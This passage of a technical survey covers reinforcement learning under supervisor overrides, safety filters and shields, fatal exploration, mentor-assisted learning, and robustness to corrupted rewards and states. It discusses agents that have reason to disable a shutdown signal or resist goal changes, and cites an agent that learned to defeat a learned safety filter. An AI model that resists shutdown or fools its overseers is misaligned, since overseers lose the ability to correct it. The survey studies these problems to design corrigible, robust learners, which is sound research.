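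Overrides can also disrupt behaviour after they end. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of past observations. During an override, this memory fills with observations from manoeuvres that the policy didn't choose. Collisions become more likely once the policy regains control, even though training leaves overridden steps out of its direct update. Their best design, which tells the policy when a supervisor has replaced its last action, had 74 percent fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard policy with memory.

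### Which action goes into the record

Q-learning converges to the same values with or without overrides only if it records the action that was executed. Suppose it instead records the action it proposed in the two-state example. Whenever it proposes a in state 2 and the supervisor forces b, it lowers its estimate for a. The override is then part of the environment, and Q-learning converges to that environment's optimal values, under which avoiding state 2 is best.

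Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers treat the effects of whisky as part of the environment and a supervisor's interruptions as changes of action, so that Q-learning handles both correctly. This requires someone to tell the two apart in advance. The modification must also depend only on the state and what the policy does there, which rules out the supervisor who runs simulations.

In robotics, the overriding system is often a safety filter, a program that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It usually stays on after training, so engineers have less reason to want a policy that doesn't account for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares treating the filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and proves that the optimal values are the same under mild assumptions. Learning can still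 stall, because the filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one. They all get the same return, so the learner can't tell which were closer to being safe.

The common remedy is to penalize the learner in proportion to the size of the correction, to give it a reason to avoid overrides. This is risky if the learner can fool the overseer. Langlois and Everitt cite a case in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter.

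Recent papers disagree about whether the critic, which estimates values, should learn from the action the learner proposed or the one that was executed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the executed action, because otherwise the critic credits outcomes to actions that were never taken. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the proposed action, because otherwise the critic has to evaluate proposals it never trained on. With a penalty for corrections, one of ten runs stalled when the critic learned from executed actions and none stalled when it learned from proposed ones, a small difference. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), which aims for a policy that works without the filter, warns that critics can overvalue unsafe proposals whose consequences the filter corrected. It therefore trains the policy only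 on the safe actions that the agents executed.

The tabular theory explains much of this disagreement. Recording proposed actions leads to the best policy with the filter on, while recording executed actions leads to the best policy without it, provided the filter leaves enough coverage.

Other researchers want overrides to influence the learner. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots that learn from a human's emergency stops without seeing the true reward. If the human stops every suboptimal action, avoiding stops is enough to identify the best policy. But many useless policies also avoid stops if the human stops only a few bad actions. In their example, the human stops a lander when it descends too fast near the ground, and a method that only avoids stops learns never to land. They get better results by also keeping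 the new policy close to an earlier one that encodes some knowledge of the task.

### Several learners at once

Recording the executed action may not be enough when other learners' actions affect the outcome. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, but not when Bob's car is too close behind. Because braking slows both cars, Bob's car learns to follow too closely, which makes Adam afraid to brake even on snow.

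Groups of learners often have no convergence guarantee even without interruptions, so El Mhamdi and colleagues don't require an optimal limit. Their property, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two conditions. Exploration must continue forever as θ rises to 1, and the distribution of the next table, given the current tables, state and action, must not depend on θ. The second condition preserves each step of learning, but interruptions may still affect the outcome. If learning can end in several equilibria, interruptions may favour one by making some updates more frequent.

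When Q-learners observe everyone's actions, the actions they observe determine the distribution of the reward and next state. This isn't true for independent learners, which see only their own actions. Suppose two independent learners each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. The second learner's greedy action is 0 and it explores with ε = 0.1, so when the first plays 0, they match 95 percent of the time. If a supervisor forces the second learner to play 1 on 90 percent of rounds, they match only 9.5 percent of the time. The first learner's estimate for 0 then falls, even though its own actions were never overridden.

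El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every learner when any of them is interrupted and discarding those steps. This doesn't bias the data, because whether an interruption takes effect doesn't depend on the step's outcome, whereas a censor deletes records after seeing the rewards. If interruptions did depend on the outcome, for example because operators marked a step as interrupted only after it led to a bad state, the learners would come to treat that state as unreachable. Discarding steps can also remove most of the data. If each of ten learners has an independent 10 percent chance of being interrupted at each step, only about 35 percent of steps remain.

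### When shutdown changes the agent itself

A shutdown or a change of goal can't always be modelled as a forced action. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a state that includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. The objection seems too broad, since the state in Langlois and Everitt's off-switch grid included the button and Q-learning still left it alone. But it holds if an interruption replaces the agent's goal and the goal is part of the state. The replacement is then an ordinary transition, and an agent that expects less reward afterwards has a reason to prevent it.

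Hudson's solution lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. It rewards each action by the value that action would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to a goal while refusing shutdown is worth 10, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting shutdown earns 10.1, more than any alternative. In a version of the off-switch grid, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended. Agents trained with a standard method almost never did, even when Hudson forced them to accept shutdown or rewarded them for it.

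The new reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on what happens next. Hudson proves that every interruptible goal must have this form if the agent always has an alternative action that makes an interruption more likely but changes little else. His definition of interruptible is stricter than Orseau and Armstrong's because it requires that the possibility of an interruption never change which actions are optimal.

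*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a class of environments where agents can shut down or alter themselves, no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its discounted sum satisfy all five requirements on a standard list for accepting correction. This doesn't contradict the theorem about Q-learning, because Q-learning under overrides doesn't maximise the reward it receives. It converges to the best policy for an environment without the supervisor. In the simulation test, that policy earned −2.6, while the best available policy earned 2.7.

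Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should be indifferent to interruption. Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither prevents interruptions nor seeks them. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires the agent not to prevent interruptions in specified circumstances but allows it to seek them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down.

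## Endless exploration where mistakes cannot be undone

Coverage requires a learner to keep trying every action, including any that would destroy it. The convergence theorems for learners that choose their own data assume that the learner can reach every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. This assumption is reasonable in a simulator that resets after every crash, but not for a learner that controls a single real machine.

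### One fatal action

Suppose one action is fatal, and a learner that has survived so far takes it with probability e(t) at step t. The probability of surviving forever is the product of 1 − e(t) over all steps. If the e(t) sum to infinity, as infinite exploration requires, this product is zero, so the learner takes the fatal action with probability 1. For example, if e(t) = 1/(t+1) from t = 1, the learner survives the first T steps with probability 1/(T+1), which is about one in a million after a million steps.

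If e(t) = 1/(t+1)² from t = 1, the factors 1 − e(t) are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product is 1/2, so the learner survives forever with probability one half. But it loses coverage, because on the same schedule it would try a harmless action only about 0.64 times on average over an infinite run, too rarely to learn the action's value.

How much this matters in practice depends on the timescale. With e(t) = 0.01/(t+1), the learner eventually dies with probability 1, but 87 percent of learners survive a million steps, and it takes about 2 × 10³⁰ steps for half of them to die. An ε-greedy learner with two actions and a constant ε of 0.1 has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, even if it ranks the fatal action lower.

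*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time. Regret is the reward the best policy would have collected from the start, minus what the learner collected. In the paper's example, action a gives a reward of 1 per step, while action b leads to a state that gives 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can only find out by acting, and in at least one of them its first action leads to the trap with probability at least one half.

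One way to restore low regret is to assume there are no traps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) assumes that a learner can recover most of the achievable value by switching to the optimal policy at any time, even if it has followed the worst policy until then.

### Optimal from here on

Another approach is to seek a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers the gap between the value of continuing optimally from the learner's current situation and the value of continuing with the learner's own policy, as in the definition of safe interruptibility. Here both values are scaled so that maximal reward forever is worth 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero in every environment of a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over all steps so far goes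 to zero in every such environment. A weakly optimal agent may make serious errors forever, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of the time.

Under both definitions, a learner that takes the fatal action at step 1 is optimal from step 2 onwards, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent counts as optimal even if it leads itself into a "hell" it can't escape. They say this seems unavoidable for learning algorithms when mistakes can be permanent.

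Even this standard is hard to meet if the environment could be anything that a computer program can generate. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic environments of this kind, for any computable discount function. In their proof, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". It then can't discover a second environment where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids this problem with an agent that explores at random, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. The agent's exploration probability goes to zero, and it is strongly optimal if it doesn't become ever more far-sighted.

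### A universal agent that accepts interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong use the weak standard to extend safe interruptibility from MDPs to all computable deterministic environments. Their agent picks the first environment on a list of these environments that fits everything it has seen, and acts optimally for it. At each step t, it also starts an exploratory burst of log t random actions with probability √(t+1) − √t, or about 1/(2√t). They prove that if interruptions take effect with probability 1 − 1/log(t+1), the agent's own policy is still weakly asymptotically optimal for the uninterrupted task. No computer could run this agent, so the theorem only shows that such an agent is possible in principle.

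The proof is by contradiction. If the agent settled on a wrong environment and kept losing value as a result, some fixed sequence of τ actions would expose the error. The probability of starting a burst at step t, choosing that sequence and escaping interruption throughout is at least a constant times (1/√t)(1/log t)^τ. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent eventually finds the error. Lattimore and Hutter's original agent started bursts with probability 1/t, which would have required interruptions to fail with probability 1/log log t, or 38 percent after a million steps, compared with 7 percent for the modified agent.

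The theorem does not protect the agent from traps. Suppose the agent always has one safe and one fatal action, and something calls for an interruption at every step. The probability that the agent starts a burst at step t with the fatal action, and that the interruption fails, is about 1/(4√t ln t). These probabilities again sum to infinity, so the agent eventually takes the fatal action with probability 1. All policies are equally bad after that, so the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal.

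### Why curiosity kills the agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this problem is general. Their argument has three premises:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones.
2. The real environment contains no "heaven". The value of the agent's situation never approaches 1, the value of maximal reward forever.
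3. Opportunities for destruction keep recurring. In some recognisable situation that arises infinitely often, a certain computable plan lasting k steps would destroy the agent with probability at least ε.

Suppose the agent carries out this plan only n times. Let a second environment be one that gives maximal reward forever once the agent completes the plan for the (n+1)th time, but is otherwise identical to the real one. Everything the agent sees fits both environments. In the second one, completing the plan once more would bring a value close to 1, but by premise 2 the agent's value stays below that by some fixed margin. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment, which contradicts premise 1.

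So the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. The agent can escape destruction only if premise 3 stops holding, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents when the opportunities take up a positive fraction of the time.

By this definition, being "incapacitated" can be milder than the word suggests. For example, a robot is incapacitated if a fence permanently keeps it away from the only cliff. Cohen and colleagues concede that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

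We should give up Premise 1, which requires the agent to keep taking seriously the idea that one more jump off the roof will lead to paradise, however many jumps have failed. An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs needn't do this. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never changing. At γ = 0.9, trying that action at the start is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never change rises to 102/103, and another try is worth less than 0.46. The agent sensibly stops, although it will miss the higher reward if the action changes at step 200.

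### Blocking dangerous actions

If someone already knows which actions are dangerous, a program called a shield can keep the learner from taking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two designs. One gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

If the actions the shield permits depend only on the current state, the learner is in effect running Q-learning in a smaller MDP with only those actions. Under the usual conditions, including coverage of the permitted actions, its estimates for them converge to the best values achievable within that MDP. The estimates for blocked actions keep their starting values.

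Those starting values can distort the other estimates if the maximum in the Q-learning target includes blocked actions. Suppose the only permitted action gives a reward of 0.5 and leads back to the same state, so its true value at γ = 0.9 is 5. If a blocked action's estimate starts at 10, the target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the permitted action's estimate converges to 9.5. Leaving blocked actions out of the maximum prevents this. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests shields that instead penalise blocked actions in the learner's value estimates. The learner avoids those actions, but the designer's penalty determines their estimates.

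That paper also concludes that safety is guaranteed only if the shield stays on after training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents still performed well when the shield was switched off after 1,000 episodes, because it had already helped them find a rare reward. But only agents with a shield always met the safety specification.

A shield's reliability depends on how accurately it represents the environment. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically builds a model of a small grid world, computes the risk of every action in every state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. Building such a model and computing these risks is much harder outside a programmed world. The risks a shield allows can also add up, since a learner that takes a 0.1 percent risk of death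 1,000 times has only a 37 percent chance of surviving.

A person could do the blocking instead. Cohen and colleagues consider this better than their own proposal if the person can recognise danger as it arises. But they point out that people may be unable to recognise some dangerous sequences of actions, and may avoid them only because the sequences are complex and unfamiliar.

### Asking for help

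Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. It sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same situation. The comparison again starts from wherever Mentee's own history has led, so it does not account for any earlier fall into a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still destroy itself by generalising badly when it acts alone.

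In simulated grids with traps, Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 percent of steps. It outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also outperformed its mentor, which avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

Kosoy proves a guarantee that accounts for falling into traps. The learner knows a finite list of possible MDPs, each paired with a possible advisor policy, and acts alone only if the action is safe under every pair it still considers plausible. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose an optimal action with some minimum probability. It therefore provides the coverage the learner can't safely get by itself. With an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ), regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of requests for help roughly as H^(1/4).

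Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the finite list. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner never observes payoffs. As T grows, the gap between the mentor's product and the learner's should go to zero, and so should the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help.

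The learner can generalise because of an assumption called local generalization. If the learner takes the mentor's action for input x′ when the input is x, the payoff differs from the payoff of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant.

This isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds, the worst-case gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to 1. The learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a learner that asks far fewer than 10,000 times has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1/20,000 chance of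 catastrophe, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds is only about 4 in a million.

The positive theorem therefore also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm predicts the mentor's action and asks for help unless the mentor gave that same action in answer to an earlier query on a close enough input. It also asks at random occasionally to improve its predictions. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 1/10,000 to the risk, or at most about 1 percent in total.

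*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs with traps and infinitely many states, where the learner must also collect reward. The learner's run is compared with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point, so if the learner falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided, all the lost reward counts against it. Because the algorithm never observes payoffs, its safety guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. These include functions that describe the chance of moving to worse states, which lets the paper derive a guarantee about reward from one about catastrophe.

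With n-dimensional states, both regret and the number of queries grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The 2024 bound on queries was T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Under both bounds, the number of queries per step falls slowly, especially in high dimensions.

| Dimensions | Increase in T needed to cut the query rate to a tenth, 2024 bound | Same, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁶ times | 10⁴ times |
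| 2 | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁶ times |
| 10 | 10⁴² times | 10²² times |

These are upper bounds, so a learner may need less help in practice. The 2025 paper suggests that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of queries, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole state space by asking.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. The learner doesn't estimate Q*, and if the mentor is mediocre, the theorem guarantees only mediocre results. The theorem also requires an exact measure of how similar two situations are. In the 2025 paper's example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a learner that compared spots only by size could treat the larger one as familiar and not ask for help.

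## Adversaries who filter, falsify or choose the data

An adversary who only picks which entry gets updated next can delay tabular Q-learning but can't change its limit. An adversary who falsifies records, or deletes them after seeing them, can change the limit. If the adversary generates all the data, there may be no correct limit, so theorists aim for low regret instead of convergence.

### Deleting records after seeing the outcome

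When a censor deletes half of the 1s from a fair 0-or-1 reward, as in the earlier example, the estimate converges to 1/3 instead of 1/2. More data makes this wrong answer look more precise. After 10,000 surviving records, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.324 to 0.343.

The censor can do only limited damage if it can delete only a limited share of the records. Deleting half of the 1s removes a quarter of all records. A censor who could delete only 1 percent of all records could move the estimate by at most about 0.005, to 0.495 or 0.505.

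A learner that knows how many records are missing can also bound the error. In the example, the surviving 1s make up a quarter of the original records, and another quarter are missing. The true mean therefore lies between 1/4, if every missing record was a 0, and 1/2, if every one was a 1. If the learner also knows the deletion probabilities, it can correct for them exactly by counting each surviving 1 twice. This fails if the censor deletes every record of some outcome, because no records of that outcome remain to reweight.

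Deleting records based on the next state distorts the transition probabilities in the same way. Suppose an action causes a crash 10 percent of the time, and nine out of ten crashes destroy the recording. Crashes make up 1.1 percent of the surviving records. Q-learning on these records converges to the optimal values of an environment in which the action causes a crash about one-ninth as often as it really does.

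### Falsifying rewards

If an adversary falsifies rewards, Q-learning converges to the optimal values for the falsified average rewards. Suppose no entry's average reward moves by more than d, and let D be the largest resulting change in any optimal value. By the Bellman equation, an entry changes by at most d through its own reward and by at most γD through the next state. So D ≤ d + γD, which gives

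D ≤ d/(1 − γ)

If the adversary changes 1 percent of rewards by up to 1, then d is 0.01, and at γ = 0.99 a value can shift by 1. This shift is small when rewards lie between 0 and 1, since values then range from 0 to 100, but it can still change which action looks best. Suppose two actions lead back to the same state, one with a reward of 0.505 and the other with a reward of 0.5. Lowering the better action's average reward by 0.01 makes the learner choose the other action and lose 0.5 in discounted reward. In general, a policy that is optimal for the falsified rewards loses at most 2d/(1 − γ), because falsification changes the value of any fixed policy by at most d/(1 − γ).

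The bound is useful only if falsified rewards have a limited size. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) gives an example without such a limit. In one state, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives −1. With probability 1 percent, the adversary replaces the reward for going left with −C and the reward for going right with C. Once C exceeds 99, going right has the higher average reward, and the adversary can make the error in the values as large as it likes by raising C further.

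A learner that knows honest rewards lie between −1 and 1 can defeat this attack by clipping, which means replacing any reward outside that range with the nearest endpoint. The average for going left then stays at 0.98 or above. The learner can also use the median of the recorded rewards instead of their average. Maity and Mitra (2025) point out in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that if an action's honest reward is always the same number and the adversary controls less than half of the records, the median eventually equals that number.

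### Falsifying next states

A falsified next state can do much more damage than a falsified reward, because the learner takes the next state as a summary of its whole future. Suppose a state pays 1 per step and always leads back to itself, so that its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. If the adversary replaces 1 percent of the rewards with 0, the estimate falls to 99. If it instead replaces 1 percent of the observed next states with a state that is worth 0, the estimate solves

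V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99V

and falls to about 50. Each falsified record hides up to 1/(1 − γ) of future reward, and the resulting error builds up over another 1/(1 − γ) steps, so the worst-case error grows with the square of the horizon.

### Robust Q-learning and the error that remains

Clipping requires a known range, which real rewards may not have. Maity and Mitra therefore assume only that uncorrupted rewards have bounded averages and a finite variance. In most of their work, the corruption follows the Huber model from robust statistics, in which the adversary is allowed to replace the record with anything at each step with independent probability ε.

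Their 2024 algorithm keeps all past rewards for each state-action pair and computes a trimmed mean. It uses half of the rewards to set a low and a high cutoff, then averages the other half after replacing any value outside the cutoffs with the nearest cutoff. This works with high probability but can occasionally fail badly, so the algorithm also caps the result. It then runs ordinary Q-learning with the capped estimate in place of the observed reward.

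Some error remains however much data arrives, even when the adversary controls only 1 percent of the records. In one environment, an action always gives a reward of 0, and the adversary replaces 1 percent of its rewards with 10. In another, the action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.01, for an average of 0.1, and the adversary draws its fake rewards from the honest distribution. The records have the same distribution in both environments, so any estimate of the average reward must be off by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the action leads back to the same state and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error in the action's value is at least 0.5 in that environment.

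The 2025 paper formalizes this kind of argument as a theorem. When honest rewards have standard deviation σ, every method has a remaining error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) in some environment, with probability at least one quarter. This error grows with the square root of ε, so an adversary who controls a hundredth as many records can still cause a tenth as much error.

In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026), the adversary may also falsify next states. The algorithm collects a large batch of records while keeping the Q-table fixed, computes robust averages from the batch, and then updates the whole Q-table once. The table below omits constants and sets the reward scale to 1. As before, μ is the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. The example uses γ = 0.9 and ε = μ = 0.01.

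| Result | What the adversary may falsify | Order of the remaining error | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maity and Mitra, 2024 | Rewards, when the learner samples every pair in each round | √ε/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Maity and Mitra, 2025 | Rewards along a single trajectory | √ε/(μ(1−γ)) | 100 |
| Maity and Mitra, 2026 | Rewards and next states | The larger of √ε/(1−γ) and ε/(1−γ)² | 1 |
| Lower bound, 2025 | Rewards | √ε/(1−γ) | 1 |

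The batches remove the factor 1/μ, so for rewards the 2026 bound matches the lower bound. Its main theorem assumes that the learner's states are independent draws from their long-run distribution, though the paper argues that the analysis extends to a single trajectory. Value estimates have a known range, so the algorithm can clip them, which makes the error from falsified next states proportional to ε instead of √ε. Clipping would do the same for rewards with a known range, so the 2024 paper's conjecture that an error of order √ε is unavoidable even for bounded rewards seems too pessimistic.

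Removing the factor 1/μ depends on the Huber model's assumption that the adversary chooses what to inject, but coin flips determine when. An adversary who could also choose when to inject could concentrate all its falsified records on the rarest pair. If that pair makes up 1 percent of the data, falsifying 0.5 percent of all records is enough to falsify half of the pair's records, and then even a median fails.

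### Falsified rewards in temporal-difference learning

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, treat the simpler task of predicting the value of a fixed policy. The standard method, TD(0), moves each state's estimate towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. If the adversary replaces rewards with probability ε, the estimates converge to

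(1 − ε) × (true values) + ε × (values under the fake rewards)

The adversary can therefore make TD(0) converge to any values it wants by choosing the fake rewards, even if it controls only one record in a thousand. The fake rewards then have to be about a thousand times larger than the change it wants to cause.

The robust version uses a median of means. It takes widely spaced records from the trajectory so that they are nearly independent, sorts them into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. When there are many more groups than falsified records, most groups contain none, so the median is close to an average of unfalsified records. The mean squared error falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a floor proportional to ε. A matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid a floor of this order.

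### Falsified updates from other machines

In large-scale training, the falsified data may come from other computers. In *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates* (Paul, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a central server minimises a function using slope measurements from many workers, some of them hostile. Workers reply at different times, and their measurements may refer to an outdated version of the model. For each worker and direction, the server keeps a running average of the reported slopes and uses only its sign, so a worker that reports a slope of a billion moves the model no farther than one that reports a slope of 1.

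If every worker measures all coordinates and fewer than half are hostile, the model converges with probability 1 to the set of points where the slope is zero. This guarantee is weaker than the one for Q-learning, because such a point may not be the best one. The result also assumes that every worker is equally likely to supply the next measurement, or that the server corrects for unequal rates. Without the correction, a hostile minority could outvote the others by replying more often. In a test on handwritten digits with 24 percent hostile workers, the method reached 80 percent accuracy in 11 to 37 seconds, depending on the attack, while the fastest competing method took 223 to 420 seconds.

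### Regret when the adversary chooses everything

All these defences rely on a majority of honest data from a fixed environment. If an adversary instead chooses every outcome and may change its behaviour between rounds, there is no true average to estimate, but the learner can still have low regret relative to the best fixed choice in hindsight.

The standard method for this problem maintains a weight for each of N experts, which can be any fixed choices or prediction rules. All weights start at 1. In each round, the learner follows an expert at random with probability pᵢ proportional to its weight, and then sees the loss ℓᵢ of every expert, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies each weight by exp(−ηℓᵢ), where η is a learning rate. If W is the total weight before the round and W′ the total after it, then

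W′/W = Σ pᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ) ≤ exp(−η Σ pᵢℓᵢ + η²/8)

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1. The sum Σ pᵢℓᵢ is the learner's expected loss in that round. Multiplying over T rounds, the final total weight is at most N exp(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the learner's expected total loss. It is also at least the weight of the best expert, exp(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total loss. Taking logarithms gives

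L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

and with η = √(8 ln N/T) the right-hand side is √(T ln N/2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107, or roughly 0.01 per round.

The derivation assumes nothing about where the losses come from. They may depend on the learner's past actions and current weights, as long as the adversary chooses them before the learner's random draw. The draw has to be random. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a deterministic learner can't achieve sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than T) against an adversary that adapts to it. Suppose the learner predicts a bit in each round using two experts, one that always predicts 0 and one that always predicts 1. An adversary who can compute the learner's prediction always chooses the other bit, so the learner is wrong in every round, while the better expert is wrong in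 at most half of them.

Low regret doesn't guarantee good results. If the bits are coin flips, even the best expert is wrong about half the time. The guarantee also weakens under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the choice it made. For EXP3, the standard bandit algorithm, a known bound is √(7TN ln N), or about 1,270 in the same example.

### Thresholds: easy from random samples, impossible against an adversary

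The bound for weighted experts contains ln N, so it is useless for an infinite set of experts. Whether learning is still possible depends on where the data comes from. Threshold rules, for example, label a number between 0 and 1 as positive if it is at least some cutoff, and there are infinitely many cutoffs.

Suppose the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and some threshold labels them all correctly. A learner can pick any threshold that fits the examples so far. After 1,000 examples, the probability that the learner's threshold mislabels more than 1 percent of future cases is at most 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is less than 1 in 10,000.

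This works because thresholds have a Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points positive and the larger negative. When the examples are independent, a class of rules is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

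Against an adaptive adversary, the learner can do no better than guess. The adversary first presents 0.5 and labels it by a coin flip. If the label is negative, the threshold must be higher, so the adversary presents 0.75 next; if it is positive, the adversary presents 0.25. It keeps halving the interval of possible thresholds in this way, flipping a coin for each label. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, but some threshold fits all the labels, so the expected regret after T rounds is T/2.

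The Littlestone dimension measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. It is the largest number of yes-or-no questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, for which every sequence of answers agrees with some rule in the class. The dimension is infinite for thresholds on the whole interval, but 19 for a million possible cutoffs, because each question halves the number of cutoffs left.

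Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the best achievable regret over T rounds is proportional to √(dT) for a class with Littlestone dimension d. Earlier upper bounds had an extra factor of √(log T). Limited precision, which every computer has, therefore makes thresholds learnable again, and the regret over a fixed number of rounds grows only with the number of digits.

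### Random samples from a hostile stream

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) shows that keeping a random sample of the data an adversary sends can completely fail to protect a learner. The paper's sampler keeps each number in a stream with probability p, independently of everything else, and the adversary sees which numbers it keeps.

The adversary again starts with 0.5. It makes all later numbers larger than each number the sampler keeps and smaller than each number the sampler rejects, so every number in the sample ends up smaller than every number outside it. With 1,000 numbers and p = 0.1, the sample consists of roughly the 100 smallest, so its median lies near the 5th percentile of the stream. The adversary does this only by using each result to choose the next number, without tampering with the sampler or its coin flips.

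The attack needs about one more binary digit per round, so a stream of 1,000 numbers requires 1,000 digits of precision. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that it stops working when the possibilities are limited. Suppose we want the sample to show the share of the stream in each of M sets correctly to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to keep a uniform random sample of size

2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε²

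For all intervals on a grid of a million values, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 26,000, regardless of the stream's length. If the stream were fixed in advance, the VC dimension could replace ln M, up to a constant factor.

Alon and colleagues later replaced ln M with the Littlestone dimension, again up to a constant factor. They also proved that a sample of fixed size can represent arbitrarily long adversarial streams if and only if this dimension is finite. The same condition determines whether a learner can have low regret.

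The theorem guarantees only that the sample resembles the stream. If the adversary sends only misleading cases, a representative sample of them will be misleading too. In one of Alon and colleagues' examples, which has no malicious adversary, a navigation app estimates congestion from a sample of drivers and then reroutes them, which changes the congestion it is measuring.

### Changing rewards and changing transitions

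In an MDP, an adversary can change the rewards, the transition probabilities or both. Most papers on this problem divide time into T episodes of K steps each, use losses instead of rewards, and compare the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight.

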